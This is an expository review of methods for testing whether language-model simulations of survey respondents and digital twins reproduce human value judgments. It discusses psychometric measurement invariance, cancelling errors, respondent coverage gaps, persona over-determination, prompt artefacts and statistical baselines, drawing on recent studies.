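# Testing whether language model simulations of people preserve their value judgments

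## Simulated people and the meaning of preserving a value judgment

A simulated respondent is a set of answers that a language model gives when instructed to answer as a particular person or kind of person. The instruction, called a persona prompt, may contain a few demographic facts or a great deal of material about one real individual, such as a long interview. A simulated respondent based on extensive material about one individual is called a digital twin. Researchers, pollsters and companies use simulated respondents instead of collecting opinions from real people. Many of those opinions are value judgments, such as whether divorce is justifiable, how offensive a remark is, and whether the state should punish polluters or rely on their goodwill. Researchers test whether a simulation preserves such judgments by comparing its answers with those of a human reference sample, the real people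 whose answers it is supposed to reproduce. The result depends heavily on what they compare. Most of the tools for making this comparison well come from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes.

### Surveys, ratings and discussions

The simplest use of simulated people is to have them fill in a questionnaire. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs. They used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with a prompt that described a visit in 2020 from a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies. The prompt then described one respondent by 14 demographic variables, including age, home language, religion, ethnicity, occupation and parents' schooling, and presented the survey's questions. One set of questions concerned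 whether acts such as tax evasion, abortion or divorce are justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). When the prompt contained all the questions at once, the simulated average for euthanasia was 4.10, compared with 4.06 among the real Singaporeans. For divorce, the simulated average was 6.24, compared with 4.14.

Companies and researchers also pay people, called annotators, to rate texts for offensiveness or safety. A language model can do this job too, with an annotator's demographic profile in the prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) describe a Reddit comment whose writer hopes that certain laws will fall and that old "pseudo-religious" politicians will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it on a five-step scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". All the men chose the second or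 third step. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the third step and one chose "very offensive". Meta's Llama 70B put 46% of its probability on the second step when the prompt described a man, and 84% on "not offensive at all" when it described a woman.

A simulation can also stage a citizens' discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six Korean personas debate policy questions, with three on each side. One question was whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties and enforcement or should first try voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. In each of three rounds, every persona received the full transcript and added one turn. The researchers polled the personas privately before the debate and after every round, and found that between 35 and 50% changed position during the debate. *Before You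 Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes a cheaper format without conversation, in which 10,000 demographic personas receive balanced policy arguments and the organiser measures how far their opinions shift.

### From silicon samples to commercial twins

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the terms for this practice in *Out of One, Many* (2022), published in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Such models are often criticized for reproducing human biases, but Argyle and colleagues argued that this bias varies finely with the group the prompt describes, which makes it useful for research. A researcher can describe real survey participants to the model one by one and collect answers that follow the patterns of their groups. They called the result a silicon sample. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for the property that would make it trustworthy,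 which is the degree to which associations among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model's output mirror those in a given human group.

Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell generated texts from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's attitudes and background from the text. The text should follow naturally from the persona. The relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in comparable human data. Argyle and colleagues did not expect a simulated respondent to match the individual whose background it was given, but later sellers of digital twins have dropped this restriction.

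Low cost has been part of the appeal of simulating people from the start. The first study in *Out of One, Many* cost $29, and in 2026 Lam and colleagues paid about $302 for 60,360 complete sets of answers, 30 for each Singaporean, at roughly three seconds a set. Human surveys have also become harder to run. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, put the share of Americans who will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts at roughly 0.5 to 2%. (They publish through Verasight, which sells surveys of humans, and they found that the twins they tried could not replace human respondents.) Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write that researchers have also hoped to reach elites and small minorities, field questionnaires too long for people to sit through, and even question people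 of the past.

By 2026, simulating people had become an industry. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*, reports that Simile, a year-old startup, was valued at $2 billion. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. The only accuracy figures, 85 to 99%, come from Simile itself. Older polling firms have been more cautious. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe agents that Gallup and Simile built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. Gallup sees them as useful for pre-testing questions and modelling hard-to-reach groups, and promises not to use them in its published population estimates. YouGov sells twins of its panel members along with quick surveys of real people to check the results, and acknowledges that the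 product cannot replace studies that track opinion over time. Political parties may also start using simulated people. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team examined when campaigns can use simulated focus groups.

Independent checks have been less encouraging than the sales material. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht separates prediction, at which he thinks language models excel, from measurement. An election forecaster can use any model that produces the right number, but a measure of an attitude must stand for something in people. Recht observes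 that social scientists have not agreed on what a simulated answer stands for.

### How surveys measure values in people

Psychologists can't directly observe how much a person values tradition, so they treat it as a latent trait, a quantity they infer from answers to several items. An item is a question or statement in a questionnaire, or a text to rate. A single answer is a poor measure of the trait because it also reflects the respondent's mood, the item's wording and whatever else the item touches on. These other influences partly cancel out across several items, so what the answers have in common reflects the trait more closely.

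In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, respondents read short portraits of other people and rate how much each person resembles them, on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One tradition item describes someone who finds tradition important and tries to follow the customs of their religion or family. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Tradition, conformity and security are opposite self-direction and stimulation, and power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. People who score high on tradition should therefore tend to score low on stimulation, and a simulated population should show the same opposition. The European Social Survey, a recurring survey in some 30 countries, uses a 21-item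 version with only two items for most values, which provides little data for testing any one value.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, developed by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, is an instrument for measuring moral judgment. Its original form has 30 scored items, six for each of five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to their judgments of right and wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements.

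Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have questioned people in more than 120 societies about religion, morality and politics, mostly face to face and at home. Many of the questions, such as those on divorce and euthanasia, stand alone, and researchers combine them into scales afterwards. To test a latent trait with these data, researchers must first show that the questions they chose measure one.

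Two numbers describe how an item depends on its trait. The loading is how strongly the answer rises with the trait, and the intercept is the answer to expect when the trait is at zero, which by convention usually means the human average:

expected answer = intercept + loading × trait

For example, the item on religious and family customs, scored so that 6 means "very much like me", might have an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 0.8, with the trait measured in standard deviations. A person of average traditionalism should answer about 4.0. Someone one standard deviation above average should answer 4.8, and someone one standard deviation below should answer 3.2.

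The two numbers may not be the same in every population. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, count this among the basic concerns of psychological testing. A test of measurement invariance checks whether the items relate to the latent trait in the same way in two populations, here real people and simulated ones. A test for differential item functioning, or DIF, checks whether members of the two populations with the same level of the trait answer a particular item differently.

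### Five things that "preserved" can mean

Hullman and colleagues found little consensus on how to show that a simulation is valid. Some studies check whether it reproduces the direction of an experiment's effect, others compare whole distributions of answers, and others test whether human readers can tell simulated responses from human ones. Studies of value judgments need to distinguish five things a simulation may preserve: the individual's answer, the distribution of answers to each item, the differences between groups, the relations among items, and the relation between people's traits and their answers.

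**The individual's answer.** Digital twins are meant to match a particular person's answers, which is the most demanding kind of match. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. The simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the matched person, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer of people who share that person's profile. Richer material may help. Hullman and colleagues cite agents that a team under Joon Sung Park built from long interviews with about 1,000 people, which reproduced survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The two results use different measures, so they do not directly contradict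 each other. Park's comparison also accounts for the fact that people do not repeat their own answers perfectly. Any test of individuals should do the same, and should not require a twin to reproduce a person's answers more accurately than that person does.

A simulation could reproduce the **marginal distribution** of each item, the share of people who give each answer, even if it got every individual's answer wrong. That would satisfy many pollsters. Matching the average is only a weak check on the distribution, as the Reddit comment shows. If the five steps run from 0 to 1, the four men and the four women have the same mean rating, 0.375, but the men cluster near the middle and the women split between the extremes. Llama's predictions average about 0.36 for the male profile and 0.05 for the female one, a gender gap that is absent from the averages of the eight human ratings.

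**Differences between groups.** A simulation can also roughly match a population's overall opinion while assigning opinions to the wrong groups. Asked to choose between penalties and voluntary efforts to protect the environment, 43% of Jang and colleagues' personas chose penalties, against 54% of real Koreans, the smallest mismatch among their questions. But personas aged 60 and over chose penalties least often of any age group (32%), while in the human survey the over-60s chose them more often than people under 30 (53% against 49%). *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports a similar problem with safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models could substitute for the annotator pool as a whole, but three of them failed when the test required agreement with each demographic group. In all three cases, the group they failed to match was Latinx annotators.

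**The relations among items.** Lam and colleagues point out that a silicon sample could reproduce every average in a survey and still combine the answers in a pattern found in no human population. They mapped which answers tend to occur together, and the map from their simulated Singaporeans was very different from the human one. For the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the corresponding check is whether the simulated answers reproduce Schwartz's circle, with tradition opposite stimulation.

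Simulated people may answer an item differently from real people because they differ in the underlying trait or because the trait is linked to the answer differently. Suppose real people average 4.0 on the customs item and simulated people average 4.4. The simulated sample may be half a standard deviation more traditional, which raises the average by 0.4 when the loading is 0.8. Its answers to the other tradition items should then also be higher, in proportion to their loadings. Or the simulated people may be exactly as traditional as the real ones, while something in this item, perhaps the word "religion", raises their answers by 0.4. The item's distribution is the same in both cases. Correlations among items can't distinguish them either, because adding a constant to every answer leaves correlations unchanged. The loading can also be wrong without changing the average. If it is 1.4 instead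 of 0.8, the average stays at 4.0, but a person one standard deviation above the mean on the trait answers 5.4 instead of 4.8, and the simulation exaggerates the difference between traditional and untraditional people.

Which claim matters depends on how the simulation is used. A firm that wants the share of customers who like a slogan needs the simulation to reproduce the distribution of answers. A sociologist comparing the values of two groups by their average scale scores also needs it to preserve the link between trait and answer, because otherwise a quirk of one item can be mistaken for a difference in values. In simulated deliberation, opinions also have to change as people's would. *Before You Poll with LLMs* tests this by giving humans and personas identical information and comparing how their opinions shift, and warns that a model can match people's initial opinions and still fail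 badly to match how they change.

### The values of the model itself

Researchers also give these questionnaires to language models without a persona, to measure the model itself. Ye and colleagues review this work under the name LLM psychometrics. Researchers in this area ask whether a model's answers stay the same when the prompt changes, and whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. A human sample supplies the right answers only when the model is simulating people. For example, a persona of a devout 70-year-old is accurate if it answers as such people do, whatever the model would answer without the persona.

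A model's default answers can show through the persona it is given. One Korean question asked how to respond to the low birth rate. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol, the main model in Jang and colleagues' study, never chose the position favouring economic support. With full personas, it chose that position 11% of the time, compared with 56% of real respondents. But on a question about climate strategy, the same model chose one position 1% of the time without a persona and 97% of the time with one, compared with 70% of real respondents. A model's own score on a values questionnaire is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will simulate other people's answers.

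## Why matching averages is not enough

The easiest way to check a simulation is to compare its average answers with human ones. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a simulation can match the overall human averages and still be wrong about particular groups, questions or people.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a country consists of two equally large groups, and 70% of one and 30% of the other support a policy. Overall support is 50%. In a simulation of this country, support is 90% in the first group and 10% in the second, so the overall figure is still 50%. The simulation is accurate for a pollster who publishes only the national figure, but it would mislead anyone studying the divide between the groups, because it shows a gap of 80 percentage points instead of 40.

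Errors can also cancel across the items of a scale. For example, suppose real people average 4.0 on both items of a tradition scale. If simulated people average 4.4 on the item about religious and family customs and 3.6 on the other, their average tradition score is still 4.0. The error appears only when someone uses the items separately. A researcher who shortens the questionnaire to the customs item, which has a loading of 0.8, will overestimate the population's traditionalism by half a standard deviation.

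Even if a simulation matches the average answer to every item in every group, it may combine the answers wrongly within individual people. Suppose half of a population accepts each of two statements, and everyone who accepts one also accepts the other. Half of the simulated people also accept each statement, but they accept one independently of the other.

| Answers to the two statements | Real people | Simulated people |
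|---|---|---|
| Agree with both | 50% | 25% |
| Agree with the first only | 0% | 25% |
| Agree with the second only | 0% | 25% |
| Agree with neither | 50% | 25% |

Suppose half of a real population accepts both of two statements and the other half rejects both. A simulation matches the 50% acceptance rate for each statement but generates the two answers independently. Half of the simulated people then accept one statement and reject the other, which no real person does, and the correlation between the two answers falls from 1 to 0. People in both populations accept one statement on average, but the variance in the number they accept falls from 1 to 0.5, so the simulated public looks less divided than the real one.

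Checking the average correlation as well doesn't settle the matter, because correlations can cancel too. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans, 60 times each, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each of 136 pairs of genres, they measured how strongly liking one goes with liking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.247 for the simulated people and 0.264 for the real ones, which looks excellent. Pair by pair, however, the simulated and human values were almost unrelated (r = 0.06). The link between blues and classic rock fell from 0.40 among real people to 0.04, while the link between hip-hop and bluegrass rose from 0.07 to 0.61. (The simulated people also liked far too many genres, so in this case a look at the averages would have raised the alarm.)

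### ChatGPT as a sample of American voters

Group errors cancelled out in one of the first large tests of simulated respondents. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the demographic and political profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The model rated from 0 to 100 how warmly each person felt towards 11 groups, such as Muslims, Christians and the Republican Party. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a lenient test, since a standard deviation on these ratings is around 20 points, but the simulated averages also ranked the groups in roughly the right order.

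When Bisbee and colleagues separated the respondents by party, they found errors, often of 10 to 20 points, that pooling the parties had hidden. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme.

The simulated ratings also varied too little, which matters to researchers who use them to plan a study. The human data imply that a researcher needs 129 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties has changed since 2012, while the ChatGPT data imply that 16 are enough.

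Bisbee and colleagues then ran a regression on both datasets to relate the ratings to respondents' age, race, ideology and other characteristics, which is the kind of analysis political scientists usually want from a survey. They found that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two datasets. In 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all coefficients, the sign was reversed, so a characteristic associated with warmer feelings among real people was associated with colder ones in the simulation, or vice versa.

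Newer models still show too little variation. These figures come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete, but a study with a much stronger model and much better data found the same problem.

### Agents built from interviews

The strongest evidence that a simulation can reproduce individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model received one person's transcript at a time and answered as that person. To keep the test fair, the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview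 questions.

In the revision of November 2026, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the interview agents chose the participant's answer 69.4% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 87%. The widely quoted 85% comes from an earlier version, which used GPT-4o. When the model also received the person's answers to other survey questions, accuracy rose to 72.8%, or 92% after normalisation. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, which sells digital twins, and a fourth owns part of it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

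Normalising allows for the participants' own inconsistency, but it also makes weak simulations look good. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question scores 59.3%, or 75% after normalisation. Agents with only a demographic profile scored 60.4% before normalisation, which is hardly better. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most-common-answer score and the participants' own consistency each simulation closes. Demographic profiles close 5% of it, interviews 50%, and interviews with survey answers 67%. The interviews therefore add a great deal, though less than "87% accurate" suggests.

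People's consistency also does not set an upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. Suppose each of 100 people has an 80% chance of picking answer A, and otherwise picks B, each time they are asked a question. They will repeat their own answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always picks A will be right 80% of the time. However, all 100 simulated people will choose A, when about 20 should choose B. A simulation can thus become more accurate by giving each person's most likely answer, while losing the variety of the population.

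Park and colleagues checked for such distortions in the sample as a whole:

| Measure on the General Social Survey | Demographic profile | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation relative to participants') | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |

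The simulated people are too alike on each question, and knowing one of their opinions makes the others easier to guess than it would for a real person. The last measure in the table comes from Barrie and Cerina (2026). Their paper, *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, used it to compare 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey. Rich material about each person closed around 60% of the gap on the second and third measures, but the average correlation was still 75% too strong. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still "overstate how attitudes covary". They also found that the older GPT-4o narrowed the spread only a little when it had just demographic profiles, so a newer model is not automatically better in this respect.

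### Comparing whole respondents

A simulated sample may match a population's answers to each question but include no one who resembles a given real person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this by calculating the distance between two respondents' complete sets of answers. The distance is the average difference over all questions that both answered. Answers of 3 and 6 on a ten-point scale differ by three of nine possible steps, which counts as 0.33. Different choices from an unordered list count as 1.

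For every real person, they then find the nearest simulated person and the nearest other real person. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, compares the two sets of distances:

respondent coverage gap = D(real → simulated) / D(real → other real)

D is the 95th percentile of the distances, so 95% of real people have a neighbour within D. It emphasises people whom the simulation covers badly but ignores the most extreme cases. A value of 1 means that the simulated people cover the population as well as a second human sample would, and 1.2 means that the distance is 20% longer than it would be with that second sample.

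The measure becomes useful when there are many questions. With the two statements in the earlier example, the scrambled simulation still contains some people who accept both and some who accept neither, so every real person has a match. With ten such statements, where each real person accepts all ten or rejects all ten, a scrambled respondent will match a given person on every statement only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

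Kumagae and Kaneko took 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and 100 from the 2024 ANES (5,453 people). They divided the respondents into hundreds of overlapping groups, such as women aged 30 to 39, using up to eight attributes to define each group. For each group, six language models produced 100 simulated people. Each prompt contained one question and up to three of the answers already generated for the same simulated person. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

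For comparison, they also generated respondents with simple statistical methods. The simplest draws each answer independently from the distribution of human answers to that question within the group, which is the scrambling example on a large scale. Another, a Gaussian copula, uses the same distributions but also reproduces the correlations between pairs of answers.

| Source of the compared respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
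|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Independent draws from human marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| Six language models, marginals corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

All six models covered real people less well than a method that draws each answer independently, partly because the models also got the distribution of answers to individual questions wrong. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers so that each question had the human distribution, the models did better than independent draws. The models' answers therefore contain some information about which views go together, but much less than the copula gets from pairwise correlations. On the World Values Survey, the adjustment removed between 31% and 48% of each model's excess over 1, so most of the excess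 remained even when every question had the right distribution.

Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same groups of people they were scored against, which gave those methods an advantage. In a fairer test, they fitted the methods to 100 people from each group and scored them against 100 others. On the World Values Survey, the gap rose to 1.088 for the copula and 1.165 for independent draws, while the language models ranged from 1.186 to 1.264. On the ANES, Llama 3.3 70B roughly matched independent draws (1.273 against 1.272), but the models still did worse in every other comparison. The statistical methods cannot replace a simulation, because they need human answers to the questions being studied, but they show how much a good sample of answers should contain.

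Some tests of the relations among items would have missed the problem. Tristan Williams and colleagues proposed a score that takes each group's average answers and compares which questions rise and fall together from group to group. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members doesn't change this score, because it doesn't change the group's averages. Independent draws scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, nearly the same as the 0.995 between two halves of the human sample. A test can detect scrambled respondents only if it measures how answers combine within each person.

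Showing the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of three, narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys. In two of these twelve cases, the result was significantly better than independent draws. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano's gap fell from 1.390 to 1.253 on a subset of the ANES groups, slightly below the 1.266 of independent draws. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell slightly below that level on the ANES, but not on the World Values Survey. No setting did as well as the copula. Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 per group, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. All of these simulations used demographic and political attributes, so the results do not show how well agents built from two-hour interviews would cover a population.

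The improvement from larger models came with a loss of variety. Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the measure to find the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one, again relative to the distances among real people. A value above 1 means the simulation contains people unlike anyone in the human sample. A value below 1, when the coverage gap is still above 1, means the simulated people cluster around typical respondents and leave the others without a match. This is a form of flattening, the loss of the variety among real members of a group. On the ANES, the reversed measure was 1.189 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.838 for GPT-5.4. The larger model produced fewer implausible people, but its simulated people clustered more closely around typical respondents.

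## Designing the comparison between people and simulations

Before testing a simulation, a researcher has to choose a questionnaire, the people to compare the simulation with, what to put in the persona prompt and how to ask the questions. A poor choice can make a good simulation fail the test or a bad one pass.

### Choosing the questionnaire

The questionnaire needs several items for each value. If people and simulations differ on a single item, the difference could come from the value or from a quirk of the item. If there are two items and they disagree, researchers can't tell which one is misleading. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with six items per concern, therefore suits these tests better than the European Social Survey, which has two per value.

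The items should also measure values the same way in each human group being compared. Suppose older people answer the item on religious and family customs 0.3 steps higher than equally traditional younger people. A perfect simulation would reproduce this difference, and a simulation without it would look distorted in one or both age groups. The researcher has to test the questionnaire on humans first to interpret either result. Suchecki and Florès describe the European Social Survey's values scale as validated, but a scale that is valid in some countries or languages may not be valid in others.

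A small pilot shows whether the simulated answers vary at all. In the study by Lam and colleagues, every simulated Singaporean gave the lowest rating, "never justifiable", to seven of 19 acts, including theft, bribery and a man beating his wife. The real answers varied. An item with constant answers has no correlation with anything, so its loading can't be estimated. Such items should count as failures, because dropping them would remove the simulation's worst failures from the evidence.

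### Pairing each simulation with a person

In a paired design, the researcher builds each simulated respondent from one real participant, withholds that person's answers to the test questions, and compares them with the simulation's answers. Suchecki and Florès did this for 500 people from each of 28 countries. The two samples have the same ages, schooling and incomes, so any differences between their answers must come from how the answers were produced.

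Many studies instead compare invented personas with a survey of other people. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, warn that errors in the sample's make-up can then offset errors in its answers. For example, suppose half of a population is religious, and religious people average 5 on a tradition scale while the others average 3, so the overall average is 4. If 75% of the personas are religious and every persona answers half a point too low, the simulated average is also 4 (0.75 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 2.5).

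The information to withhold from the prompt depends on how people will use the simulation. If it will fill gaps in a panel whose members have answered many surveys, their earlier answers belong in the prompt. If it will stand in for people no one has interviewed, the prompt should contain only what would be known about them. Hou and Wang note that a person's party or earlier opinions can reveal a great deal about a political answer, so a test that includes them is weak evidence of how well a simulation will work with only demographics. They also note that if an interview already contains the answer to a test question, the model is retrieving the answer rather than predicting it.

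### Personas that imply the answer

A persona can reveal the answer to a test question without stating it. Suppose the prompt says that following rules is "very much like me", and the test question asks whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn. The model can infer the answer from the prompt's wording alone. This makes the test circular, because the researcher has supplied the judgment that the simulation is supposed to preserve.

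Suchecki and Florès measured how strongly this happens. Their personas listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and their answers to all 21 items of the values scale. For each of 15 attitude questions, they used a regression to predict the answers from these attributes. They then expressed the predictable variation on a human scale:

persona-driven variation = R² × variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers

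Persona-driven variation is the variance in answers that a regression on the persona predicts, given here as a share of the total variance among real people. Averaged over the questions, it was 0.19 for real people, 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès use the term over-determination for this pattern, in which the persona determines the simulated answer far more than it determines the real person's. On the obedience question, the figure was 0.23 for people and 1.22 for both models, so the personas alone produced more variation than the total among real people. The item on following rules accounted for 67% of the predicted variation in GPT-5-mini's answers to that question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the item on caring for nature accounted for 62%, compared with 25% among real people, whose country was a better predictor.

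Suchecki and Florès then removed, for each question, the three attributes most strongly tied to GPT-5-mini's answers. Across 1,000 personas, this cut persona-driven variation from 0.43 to 0.23. Replacing the three values with "not recorded" cut it to 0.22, so the drop came from the missing information, not the shorter prompt. The other 28 attributes partly made up for the loss, explaining 0.18 of the variation when the model saw the full persona and 0.23 when it saw only those 28.

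If the persona contains answers to a values scale, the same scale can't be used to test the simulation. A single attribute in the persona can also influence several answers at once. In GPT-5-mini, the item on following rules was the strongest predictor of support for both obedience and loyalty to leaders. Such answers may correlate more strongly in the simulation than among people, and a test of the relations among items would then partly measure the persona. A sensible check is to run the comparison with and without the attributes closest in meaning to the test items. If the simulation does well only with those attributes, it can extend known values to similar questions, but it has not been shown to infer values from a person's background.

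### Artefacts of the prompt

Early studies found that models' survey answers depended heavily on details unrelated to opinion. As Hou and Wang recount, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) asked many models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and found that the labels and order of the options affected the answers. When they randomised the order, many models' answers moved towards an even spread over the options. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) varied the wording and design of questions for nine models and found that these changes did not reliably shift the models' answers in the way they shift people's.

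Newer checks show that the effect of answer order depends on the model and the format, so a check in one format does not cover another. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a very small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects in newer models answering without personas. But GPT-5-mini's answers shifted by 23 percentage points towards the last option in yes/no questions, and by 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view in an open answer.

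The best starting point is the procedure the human respondents went through. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a comparison that kept the wording and language of the human survey and ran the rating scale in both its original and reversed order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* averages over the two orders, which reduces the model's bias. However, Hou and Wang point out that if the people all saw one order, averaging over several orders no longer simulates the same survey. The safest approach is to report the original order as the main result and the reversed one beside it. *QSTN* (2025) presents software that automates such variations of questions, options and labels.

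**Persona wording.** Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five open models with nine ways of describing a demographic group. These combined three formats (addressing the model as the person, describing someone in the third person, or an interview) with three ways of conveying identity (a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description or a list of categories). Interviews and names led to fewer stereotypes and closer matches with human opinions. Attribute order can matter too. Suchecki and Florès always put the values last, just before the question, so some of the values' influence may come from their position. Kumagae and Kaneko randomised the order and varied the wording across simulated respondents.

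**One item or all together.** If the model answers each item in a separate call, only the persona prompt can relate a persona's answers to each other. Real people with the same profile still differ in their underlying values, and these differences link their answers across items. Hou and Wang show that separate calls remove this link, even if every answer has the right distribution within each profile. A test of the relations among items therefore needs all the items in one prompt, or a record of earlier answers in each new prompt. Researchers have often avoided this because earlier questions might influence later answers, but that happens with people too. When Lam and colleagues asked all their moral questions at once, the strength of the links between pairs of questions correlated at 0.69 with the human pattern, compared with 0.57 when they asked in small blocks.

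**Answer format.** *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compares asking models to choose options with asking them for probabilities. In 85 of 206 combinations of model and option, no simulated respondent chose the option, whereas every option received some weight when models gave probabilities. But separate probabilities for each item do not show which answers belong to the same person, so they suit a test of distributions better than a test of latent traits.

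**Reasoning and model version.** More reasoning does not reliably make simulations more accurate. Suchecki and Florès cite a Pew study in which simulated answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Researchers should keep the setting fixed and use a dated version of the model, since providers change the models they serve. When Suchecki and Florès used GPT-5-mini again for a later experiment, they repeated some of the original prompts. The new answers matched the old ones 69.9% of the time, about as often as answers from two back-to-back calls matched each other (70.5%), so the model had probably not changed.

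**Memorised questionnaires.** An established questionnaire is also likely to be in the training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models can recall the items and scoring of well-known inventories and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Survey results can be in the training data too. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's accuracy by how many randomly chosen people would estimate a population's answers equally well. Claude Fable 5.2 was equivalent to 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorised results. Collecting new human data after the model's training guards against memorised results but not memorised items. To address memorised items, researchers can reword some of them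 and check that both people and models answer the new versions like the old ones.

### What to compare the simulation with

A simulation's score means little unless we know how people and simple methods would score on the same test. The human ceiling is how closely a second set of human answers, from the same people or a new sample, agrees with the human reference sample. For a test of individuals, researchers ask the same people twice. For a test of a population, the simplest method is to split the human sample at random and compare the halves. If the halves fail the test about as often as the simulation does, the test is too strict or the sample too small. Lam and colleagues instead redrew their sample from the same 2,012 people, which is convenient, but samples that share people look more alike than separate ones.

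Simple statistical methods, such as the independent draws and the Gaussian copula that Kumagae and Kaneko used, provide a lower standard. A copula specifies how answers to different questions vary together without changing the distribution of answers to each question. To generate a respondent with a Gaussian copula, the researcher draws one normally distributed number per question, with the numbers correlated as the human answers are, and converts each number into an answer. If 30% of people choose the lowest option, the lowest 30% of the numbers become that option. The researcher must fit the copula to different people from those it is scored against, as in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a psychometric audit of simulated respondents.

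The natural baseline for predicting individuals' answers is a regression that is trained on human answers and uses the same attributes as the model. Suchecki and Florès's regression reached a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers of people outside its training data, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The personas therefore contained useful information that the models did not use. The regression had one advantage, because it learned from thousands of human answers to the test questions, which a simulation would normally replace.

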